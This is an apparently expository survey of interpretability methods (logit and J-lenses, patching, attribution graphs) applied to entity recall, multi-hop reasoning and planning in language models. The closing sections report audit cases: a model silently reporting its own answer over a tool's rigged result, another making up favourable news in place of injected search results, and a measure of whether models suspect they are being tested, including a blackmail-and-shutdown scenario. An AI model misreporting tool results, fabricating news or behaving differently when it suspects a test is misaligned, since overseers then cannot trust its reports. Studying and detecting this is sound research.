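A J-lens direction makes its word more likely to appear in the output, so an edit along it may only push the model to say that word. This looks like what happened with the swap at the last token in *MicroLens*, where the model named a state when it should have named a capital. If a researcher had asked only for the state, the same answer would have counted as a success.

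The best protection is to predict an answer that doesn't contain the edited word. Swapping in "ant" should produce "6", and changing "reward" to "penalty" should produce odd numbers. An edit that merely promoted "ant" would produce "ant". Tests that ask the model to name the swapped concept, such as the language of a passage, are weaker because an edit could pass them just by promoting that word. The inferences about authors and currencies in the same experiment don't have this weakness.

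### Backup copies

If the model has the same concept at several tokens, removing it from one may have no effect because another copy replaces it, which can make the concept look unused. He and Wu built a version of their model with a second route for the same information. Removing the first route hardly affected performance, but changing the message it carried still changed the answers. The model had been using the first route, and the second made up for its removal.

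A swap is often better than a deletion for this reason. Deleting "spider" at "webs" leaves nothing to compete with any copy at "is", while inserting "ant" adds a conflicting concept that may change the logits even if "8" remains the top answer. But a swap at one token can also fail if the other copies are strong enough, so the onset test includes a run that edits every copy.

Copies of later steps can cause the same problem. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, using questions that lead from an initial concept through an intermediate one to an answer. Editing only the initial concept could redirect the final answer. Editing the intermediate concept too gave better control, perhaps because some of the original intermediate concept remained after the first edit.

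### States outside the normal range

Editing a hidden state may produce one the model would never produce by itself. After the spider swap, for example, the state represents an ant but still reflects spinning and webs. The later layers were not trained on such a mixture, so their response may be poor evidence of how they normally work. Stronger edits increase this risk. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a planned rhyme, some of the output became incoherent.

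Whole-state patches avoid part of the problem because each patched state comes from a real run. They can still create combinations of states that never occur naturally, and they change more than the concept under test. A swap and a whole-state patch have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is more convincing than either result alone.

A control edit of the same size, like the random vector in the reward experiment, shows how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. A related concept makes a stricter control, because a random direction may have little effect on the later layers. In the experiment on avoiding "France", Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed another concept from the same category by an equal amount. This changed how often the model avoided the implied country slightly, but far less than suppressing the country itself did.

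The researcher should also try the edit at several strengths and check answers it shouldn't affect. If swapping "spider" for "ant" at low strength changes the number of legs the model gives but leaves an unrelated sum correct, general disturbance is unlikely to explain the change. If the number changes only at a strength where the sum also goes wrong, the edit has probably damaged the model, and the trial shouldn't count as evidence that the model uses "spider".

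## Facts and entities recalled before they are named

Before a model can use a fact about someone, it has to identify that person. The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" doesn't include the word "basketball". To complete it, the model has to identify the athlete from two common names, retrieve his sport from its weights and move that information to the last token. Researchers have traced these steps separately, mostly in open models that are small and old by current standards.

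### Joining the parts of a name

At "Michael", the causal mask limits the model to a first name that millions of people share, so a readout of "basketball" there could only reflect a guess. "Jordan" is the first token where the model can combine both names. The state there starts as the embedding of "Jordan", which is also the name of a country and a river, and the model needs a few layers to add the information from "Michael" and represent the athlete.

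In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues followed this process for "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took the state at "Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. They patched each one into a prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions, so that the model would give a similar description of the patched entity.

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
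| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

The description first covered only "Wales", then "Princess of Wales", and finally the whole name. Someone who read only layer 2 would have concluded that the model was processing a country, although four layers later the description of the same token was of Diana. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and then of Alexander.

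A larger test used the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a set of trivia questions. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then gradually less similar. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that their method causes the decline. When they patch at a higher layer, the lower layers have already processed the placeholder "x", and the model can still draw on that placeholder as it writes the description. Descriptions of rare entities were much worse, but the test can't show whether the model failed to identify them or identified them but knew little about them.

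In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what becomes harder to read from hidden states as a model combines the tokens of a name. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at a position, the next token or one of the three before it. They tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completes correctly. At the last token of a subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on both the current and preceding tokens fell quickly in the early layers. This didn't happen at "Star" or at tokens outside the subject. Accuracy also fell this way for ordinary words that the tokeniser splits, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

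Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and take it as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. The term is probably too strong, because a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the final-layer state at "Wars" still almost surely determines the text up to that point. The pieces may only have become hard to read with a linear probe.

They also turned the effect into a score for how far a model treats a run of n tokens, from position p to position q, as one unit:

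score = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n), summed over t from p to q and over i = −1 and −2

Here δ(t, i) is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that the probe at t gives to the correct token at t + i. Its sign in the score is plus if t + i is inside the run and minus if it is outside. For example, "Calgary" splits into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The run "g", "ary" loses points because the probability of "Cal", which is outside the run, also falls at "g".

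On 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 runs for Llama-2-7b, and 44.9% of them were split words or names. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of about 900 were, though others were set phrases such as "gold medalists". The method found under 2% of the split words in the articles for either model, so it can't reliably show whether a model has joined the tokens of a particular name. But the drop in the probes' accuracy does show that something special happens at a name's last token, which is a good reason to count onsets from there.

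The last token of a name isn't always necessary to tell which entity is meant. Feucht and colleagues note that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have settled on the Eiffel Tower, whereas "Space" could still lead to the Space Needle, a space station or *Space Jam*. An onset before the end of a name therefore suggests that the model has predicted the name, though that prediction may be very safe. A description at "Wales" that fits Diana and no other princess supports the stronger claim that the model has identified her. Even then, the patched run could have assembled the name itself from a state that contained its parts.

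### Facts retrieved before the text asks for them

The model processes "Jordan" before it reaches "plays the sport of", so its hidden state at "Jordan" is the same whether the text continues with his sport, his birthplace or his shoe size. If "basketball" can be read from that state, the model has retrieved it before the text indicates which fact is needed.

Two earlier groups of researchers established this. Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, which patches states from a normal run into a run on the same prompt with random noise added. The states that restore the right answer show where the fact passes through. According to Feucht and colleagues, Meng and colleagues found that facts about the Space Needle were concentrated at "le", the last token of the name. Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen tokens and watched for changes in the answer. In Agarwal's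 summary of their result, feedforward networks in early layers enrich the subject's last token with facts, information about the relation (here, playing a sport) moves to the end of the prompt, and attention heads then extract the fact that matches the relation. A 2023 study of athletes and their sports by Nanda and colleagues fits this account.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues later tested whether the facts are there even when no question follows. They took passages from Wikipedia that mention a subject and saved the state at the last token of its name in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Then they patched this state into a short prompt such as "The largest city in x". For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the same states. Three of their twelve kinds of fact show how much the results vary:

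| Fact | Patchscope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| A company's CEO | 47.8% | 5.0% |
| A country's currency | 51.0% | 17.7% |
| An athlete's sport | 46.3% | 53.8% |

The patchscope's higher scores don't prove that the CEO's name was in the hidden state, since the patched run could have derived it from the company. The probe's low score doesn't prove that the name was absent, since almost every company has a different CEO and a probe can't return a name that wasn't in its training data. The probe's result on sports is more useful because there are few enough sports for it to learn a direction for each, and it has no layers that could derive the sport from other information. However, a Wikipedia passage may mention basketball before the player, in which case the probe could be detecting the earlier word.

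Later work has complicated the sequence of steps. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, review studies in which mechanisms at the subject, the relation and the last token add up to produce the answer. For example, the words "plays the sport of" could raise the scores of all sports, while "Jordan" raises the scores of everything the model associates with him. "Basketball" would then win because both raise its score. On this account, the fact at "Jordan" is only one of several contributions, and the model may sometimes reach the answer without it.

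Reading "basketball" from the hidden state at "Jordan" supports only the claim that the model associates the two. It doesn't show that the model is about to mention basketball or is working on a question about sport. Evidence that the model has selected the sport must come from later tokens, whose hidden states can reflect the question.

Lenses may also fail to show simple recall. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude can recall a single fact without the J-lens directions, but needs them for two-step questions. Claude can therefore still answer correctly when the J-lens shows nothing at "Jordan".

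### How the fact reaches the last token

The prompt's last token has to receive information about both the relation and the entity. Agarwal measured when each begins to control the output by replacing the last token's state with one from another prompt. To test the relation, Agarwal put the state from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is" and counted the patch as a success if the model answered "French". The entity test put the state from "The capital of Japan is" into the same prompt and counted "Tokyo" as a success. The table shows when each test reaches a success rate of 0.4.

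| Model | Number of layers | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity does. Agarwal patched only every second layer, so the gap spans five to eight tested layers.

In a further control, the two prompts differ in both country and relation. If the state from "The official language of Japan is" is patched into the prompt about the capital of France, the model can answer "Paris", "Japanese" or "French". "Paris" means that the patch had no effect, "Japanese" that it carried over a finished answer, and "French" that it supplied the relation while the model took the country from its own prompt. At the best middle layer of each model, 79 to 86% of answers were of the "French" kind, and at most 11% copied the donor prompt's answer.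 Copied answers became common only in late layers.

Agarwal then replaced the state at the entity's own token, for example swapping the state for "France" with the one for "Japan". In the early and middle layers, this changed the answer 90 to 100% of the time, while patches at the last token worked in about 2.4% of cases. In late layers, patches worked 2 to 4% of the time at the entity's token and 88 to 97% at the last token. Agarwal concludes that the entity is available from the earliest layers but reaches the last token late.

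The early successes, in the lowest layers, show only that the word "Japan" is present, not that the model has retrieved anything about the country. The late failures are more informative, because once changing the state at "France" no longer affects the answer, the information used for the answer must already have moved to later tokens.

These onsets also mark when the entity at the last token takes control of the output, and a readout might find it there earlier. A patched-in "Japan" could fail in a middle layer because later layers still attend to "France" and override it. All eight of Agarwal's templates also put the relation first, as in "The plural of X is", so the experiments don't test prompts that start with the entity, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Geva and colleagues did find the same order of onsets by blocking attention, which makes it less likely that patching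 alone produced it.

The late arrival of the entity fits the results of a different experiment, in which the model only has to repeat a name from its prompt. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) let only a limited window of layers in Qwen3-8B attend to the name. The model never recovered the name when the window was in the first half of the 36 layers. Recovery was nearly complete with twelve-layer windows in the second half, where the layers around layer 20 and near the end mattered most.

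They also stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position where the model writes the answer attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave the right person in the wrong words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave the wrong person or no name at all. So even when a hidden state identifies the person, the model may not be able to produce the exact name from it.

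Most of the words around a name didn't store the entity. They sometimes did if they described it correctly and specifically, as "a physicist" does for Einstein, but "a human" was too general. So a reader that finds Einstein at his name but at none of the next five tokens may be accurate, because the model can go back to the name later.

### Reading the relation from attention heads

Popovič and Färber tried to read the relation just before the model writes the second entity. A layer's attention consists of many parallel heads, and each adds its own vector to the state. In the simplified notation for attention, the contribution of one head at position t is

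c(t) = Σ a(t, j) · h(j, l−1) · W, summed over all positions j ≤ t, with the head's own a and W

Since this is a sum over positions, it also shows how much each earlier token contributed. In the prompts, the model has to repeat a sentence and fill in its two blanks. One example describes a woman who is married to a Bollywood actor and has two children. When the model has written "Jackie Shroff" for the actor and is about to write "Tiger Shroff" for one of the children, the probe has to identify the relation "child".

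Probes on the separate head contributions, trained on five examples of each of five relations, identified the relation 90 to 91% of the time in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 91%, compared with 87% for a probe on the attention state as a whole. The rate for the probe on head contributions fell to 65% when it received only what the heads had taken from the last token of the first entity's name. Much of the information about the relation must therefore come from other words, which agrees with the idea that the relation and the entity reach the last token by partly separate routes.

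The sentence in the prompt already contains words such as "mother of", so these results could occur even if the model had recalled nothing. Popovič and Färber looked for probes that merely respond to such wording and found that this could explain only a small fraction of the errors. Their method for tracing a prediction back to heads and tokens shows what the probe responds to, but not how the model arrives at the name. If we read out "child" at this position, we know what kind of entity is coming, but "Tiger Shroff" could still be missing from the state.

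### Entities that the text only describes

The prompt "The star of *Space Jam* plays the sport of" refers to Michael Jordan without naming him. He is a bridge entity, the unnamed link between the prompt and the answer, and "Jam" is the first token at which the model can identify him. But the model could answer "basketball" without identifying him, because the film is about basketball and its title often appears near that word. Research on bridge entities therefore has to show both that the model identifies the entity and that its answer depends on doing so.

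Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether models recall an entity that the prompt describes but doesn't name. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They applied the logit lens at the end of the song's title and measured the probability of "Stevie", the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they replaced the song with one by another singer, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, "Stevie" was more probable with the original song than with the replacement in 71% of prompts for LLaMA-2 7B, 72% for the 13B model and 78% for the 70B model, where chance is 50%.

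For the 7B model, however, the best layer was the last one, which is too late for "Stevie" to reach the end of the prompt. In a second version, the researchers kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The 7B model's rate then peaked at 63% in layer 20, early enough that the name could still have contributed to the answer.

To test the second step, they moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that makes "Stevie" more likely and checked whether the model's predictions became more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64, 65 and 61% of prompts for the three sizes, where chance was again 50%. Larger models were therefore better at the first step but not at the second.

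In the 7B model, 46% of prompts passed both tests. If the tests were independent, we would expect about 45% (0.71 × 0.64). The averages are therefore no evidence that the prompts with a recognisable bridge entity are also the ones where it matters. But the results varied greatly by question type, and for up to 12 of the 52 types, more than 64% of prompts passed both tests.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens in *Hopping Too Late*, with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They removed prompts that the model could still answer when the song or "the performer of" was left out. They then compared prompts that the model answered correctly with ones where it could answer a question about each fact separately but failed to combine them. The table shows how often they could decode the intermediate entity (John Lennon in this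 example) and the answer (Yoko Ono), and the average layer where each could first be decoded.

| Model and outcome | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, right | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, wrong | 46%, layer 11.9 | 25%, layer 15.3 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, right | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
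| LLaMA 3 70B, wrong | 57%, layer 29.2 | 46%, layer 34.5 | 50%, layer 35.9 |

Across six models, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the first description in 41 to 78% of cases, usually in lower layers than those where the answer appeared at the last token, as a two-step chain requires. The bridge entity also appeared at "is" in many cases, but in both models in the table it did so in later layers, on average, than the answer did when the model was right. These averages cover different sets of prompts, so they only suggest that Lennon's appearance at "is" isn't always a step towards Ono, and that one state can contain more than one entity.

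The criterion for a hit was generous. In a 32-layer model such as LLaMA 3 8B, Biran and colleagues patched the state from each layer into each layer of the target run and sampled three continuations each time, which gives about 3,000 chances per prompt to produce Lennon's name. To judge the hit rates, we would need to know how often the same search produces another singer's name.

### Why the second step fails

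A model can recall that Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Ono was his wife, yet fail to connect the two facts. Biran and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers. The model can retrieve facts about Lennon in its lower layers if the prompt names him. If it has to infer him from the song, a representation of Lennon forms at the word "Imagine" only after several layers and reaches the word "is" later still. By then, the computation may already have passed the layers that store the fact about his wife. Fan and colleagues' small models similarly ran out of layers when tracking a changing value.

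The onsets give this explanation only modest support. If it is right, the bridge entity should appear later when the model fails. It appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with a method called back-patching. They saved a state from a higher layer, put it into a lower layer at the same token and ran the model again, which gave the model extra layers to finish the lookup. For 32 to 66% of the failed prompts, some combination of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and one success was enough, so part of this result could be luck. Still, it shows that the model often had the missing fact and could retrieve it when it had the information at a lower layer.

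Ghandeharioun and colleagues got a similar result by moving the bridge entity earlier in the prompt. For prompts such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic", they took the hidden state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic" and patched it in just before that phrase. Vicuna 13B went from 9 to 23 correct answers on 46 prompts, again counting a prompt as solved if any pair of layers worked.

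Failure also depends heavily on what the bridge is. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to rule out answers that come from words occurring together. They kept only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document in a collection of 4.8 billion. They also excluded questions that a model could answer with the first entity removed. Among questions where a model knew both separate facts, these were the success rates without written reasoning:

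| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall rates are low mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 test questions have a year as the intermediate answer and only 166 have a country. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it got 92.8% right. The screening also lowered the rates, which were about three times as high on a similar set of unscreened questions.

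The researchers then used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B to look for the bridge entity at the end of its description. They found it more often when it was a country than when it was a year. We would expect this if the model fails because it never identifies the year, but the comparison involves only two kinds of entity, and years may be harder to decode.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They replaced the model's feedforward networks with an approximation made of 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than single neurons. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows which features strengthen which others on the way to the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine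 with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both routes.

The graph describes the approximation, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals, but barely changed the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

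The last result is the strongest, for the same reason as the swap of "spider" for "ant". The shortcut from Dallas leads to Austin, so it can't explain Sacramento. When the researchers inserted places that aren't U.S. states, they sometimes needed much stronger edits, perhaps because such places fit less well into a question about a state. Lindsey and colleagues say that they get satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they present the successes, so the example shows that the model can do this but not how often it does.

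Attribution graphs show the path between concepts, while a token-by-token reading shows where in the text a concept becomes available. *MicroLens* did this reading for the same prompt in a Gemma model, finding Texas in the hidden state at "Dallas" and swapping it for another concept. The readout and the swap together support calling Texas a step in a chain, whereas the readout alone would support only an association, because most texts about Dallas have something to do with Texas.

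### Two-step recall in newer models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in 2026, Claude answered two-step questions almost perfectly before the researchers removed any J-lens directions. That is far above the 8% from 2024, but the questions were different, and the 2024 set was almost entirely about years. Running the 2024 questions on current models would be a fairer comparison.

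The swaps of bridge entities in the same study measure how often the answer changes to match a new bridge entity, not how often the model is right. They address the problem of shortcuts in a way that screening questions can't, because a memorised link between the first entity and the answer would keep producing the original answer after the swap. A failed swap is only weak evidence that the model relied on such a link.

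## Plans and judgements that appear before the reply

So far, the concepts have come from text the model had already read, such as a spider, a singer or the state that contains Dallas. Hidden states can also contain information about text the model hasn't written yet, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. They can also contain judgements the model may never write down, such as that someone might be testing it.

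### How far ahead one state predicts

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Future Lens*. They used GPT-J's hidden state at a single token to try to predict what the model would write up to four tokens later. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, they would test whether the state at "in" contains "York" as well as the next token, "New".

One of their methods was a linear map from the hidden state to a later final-layer state. Others patched the state into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there. The most accurate used a prompt made of ten learned vectors, which the researchers had optimised for this purpose. These are the accuracies at each method's best layer:

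| Method | Next token | Two ahead | Three ahead | Four ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching into a learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Patching into an ordinary prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |

For comparison, a table of common word pairs was right 20.1% of the time at two tokens ahead. The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read in the last layer. The prompt's accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% at the lowest confidence to 95% at the highest.

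The patching figures overstate how much a single hidden state contains, because the patched run also receives the tokens in between. When it predicts "York", it already has "New" as ordinary text, and when it predicts the fourth token, it has the first three. This probably explains why patching accuracy hardly falls with distance, and even rises with the ordinary prompt. The linear map receives only the hidden state, and its accuracy drops by almost half between two and four tokens ahead.

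Later work also found a short range in ordinary text. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained linear probes on three larger open models. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency in any layer. They were trained on only 1,000 texts, so a better probe might work somewhat further ahead. The range also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before the first output token mostly concerned the next few tokens when models generated text from a formal grammar, but reached further ahead when they had to find a path.

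### Preparation or coincidence

Training scores a model at each position on how well it predicts the next token, so it isn't obvious why a hidden state should contain information about tokens after that. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* describes two possible reasons. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one token because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Training can produce this because later positions read earlier states through attention, so training on an error at a later token also adjusts how the model computes those earlier states. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that help predict the next token happen to be useful later as well.

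To separate the two, the study trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later tokens can't change how the model learns to compute earlier states. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but it doesn't learn to prepare them for later tokens. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must gain a lot from pre-caching.

In an artificial task where preparation was essential, an ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and a myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. This shows that models can learn to prepare. But on ordinary text, the small model GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap between normal and myopic training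 grew with model size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result is weak evidence about today's largest models.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. They also describe a third mechanism, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature at positions where the feature helps, it may also compute that feature at other positions.

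They then examined Gemma 2 2B. They removed sparse autoencoder features one at a time and compared each removal's effect on the next prediction with its total effect on later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The map relied less on features whose effects came mostly later, which Rofin and colleagues call strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

I would draw a narrower conclusion, if the losses on children's stories are anything to go by.

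The models clearly benefit from preparing something, but not necessarily the upcoming words. For instance, many of the features with the most delayed effects concern code or formal structure. Reading a later word from an early state is therefore weak evidence that the model prepared that word, and failing to read one does little to show that the model prepared nothing.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write both a particular later word or concept and the earlier words that lead up to it. Predictable future tokens are not enough, since a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has them without needing a plan.

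The simplest test is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In Qwen-3 models, features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely in models that had wrongly chosen "a". The features had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". This meets the stricter standard for planning, but the model is planning only one word beyond the next.

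### Rhymes at the line break

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of the first line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description at the line break also mentioned a rabbit but included some confabulated details.

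They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the difference to steer the state at the line break. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some replies were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

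The state at the line break can therefore affect the end of the next line. But "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit may only have made that word more likely. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the model didn't switch to another plan that suited the poem. The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. On Haiku 3.5, replacing the whole state consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA was at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

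*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which the edit also changes an earlier word. After "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned word had influenced the word before it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires. But the researchers applied the swap at every token, so "light" was also present in the state just before "morning". The experiment shows that the model planned one word ahead, but not that it relied on the "fight" at the start of the line.

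Ma and Rui tested the line break separately in open models. Their probes could predict the rhyming word there, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the word much better at the line break than at the first token of the new line. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden states at one token, in all layers at once, with states from a couplet that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme.

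| Model | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the rhyme word lost its influence around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break gained it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for most of this transfer. The test used only five pairs of couplets, but the difference between the models is too large for the small sample to matter much. The test also counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so Gemma may have carried over the sound without choosing a word.

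The other models seem to go back to the first line for the sound when they reach the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that, near the end of the second line, Qwen-3's features for the end of a line of poetry become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, which supplies the sound. Steering the rhyme features there changed the final rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models. But the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so there was little sign that the models planned backwards from the rhyme.

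*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which seems to contradict these results. The disagreement is partly about location, since Ma and Rui report that the study also found that most of the models keep the relevant information at the last word of the first line.

### Russian before vodka

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to some English prompts. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, which looked like the obvious trigger.

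Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the NLA's descriptions along the prompt and found that they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka". Because of the causal mask, "vodka" cannot have produced those earlier mentions. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so the choice of language didn't depend on that word. In four other transcripts, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions also named the right language well before the reply.

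Because the languages appeared before any plausible clue, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight traces in the English. They later found training examples of this kind.

The onset was useful here mainly because it ruled out the obvious explanation. The link between the early "Russian" and the reply is less certain, because replacing "vodka" tests the word and not the hidden state. Editing the language in the early states would test that link, and retraining without the faulty examples would test whether those examples caused the problem.

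### The answer that outweighed the tool

During an audit of Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question. When the model wrote its final answer, it drew more strongly on its own earlier result than on the tool's 492.

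The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports their account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether the model planned to deceive.

The J-lens, another method for reading hidden states, gives a different onset. In an audit case where the same model silently corrected a tool's output, Gurnee and colleagues found "hiding" in the J-lens at the tool call, before the wrong result had arrived, and "secret" immediately after it. "Hiding" probably reflects the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, and "secret" might too. Still, the NLA's earlier descriptions didn't mention deception, but that is only weak evidence that the model didn't intend to deceive.

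The J-lens can also help explain why a model ignored something. When Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research, an auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these out of its reply and made up more favourable news. "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" were prominent in the J-lens while the model was reading the results, which suggests that it hadn't simply missed them, as someone who saw only the reply might think.

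### Suspecting a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so developers want to detect the suspicion even when the model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and generated an NLA description at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and the transcript counted as "aware" if at least one did.

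The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. There is no independent record of what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the rate on all 6 evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they rewrote.

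The measure failed in one important case. In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. It said outright that this was a test more often than the NLA measure flagged it. The main reason is probably sampling, because such a statement takes up only a small part of a response with thousands of tokens. If a share q of the tokens would produce a positive description, the chance of finding at least one among 50 is

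1 − (1 − q)^50

If 20 tokens out of 4,000 would do so, q is 0.005 and the chance is only 22%. Sampling isn't the whole explanation, because even descriptions at tokens next to the statement didn't mention a test.

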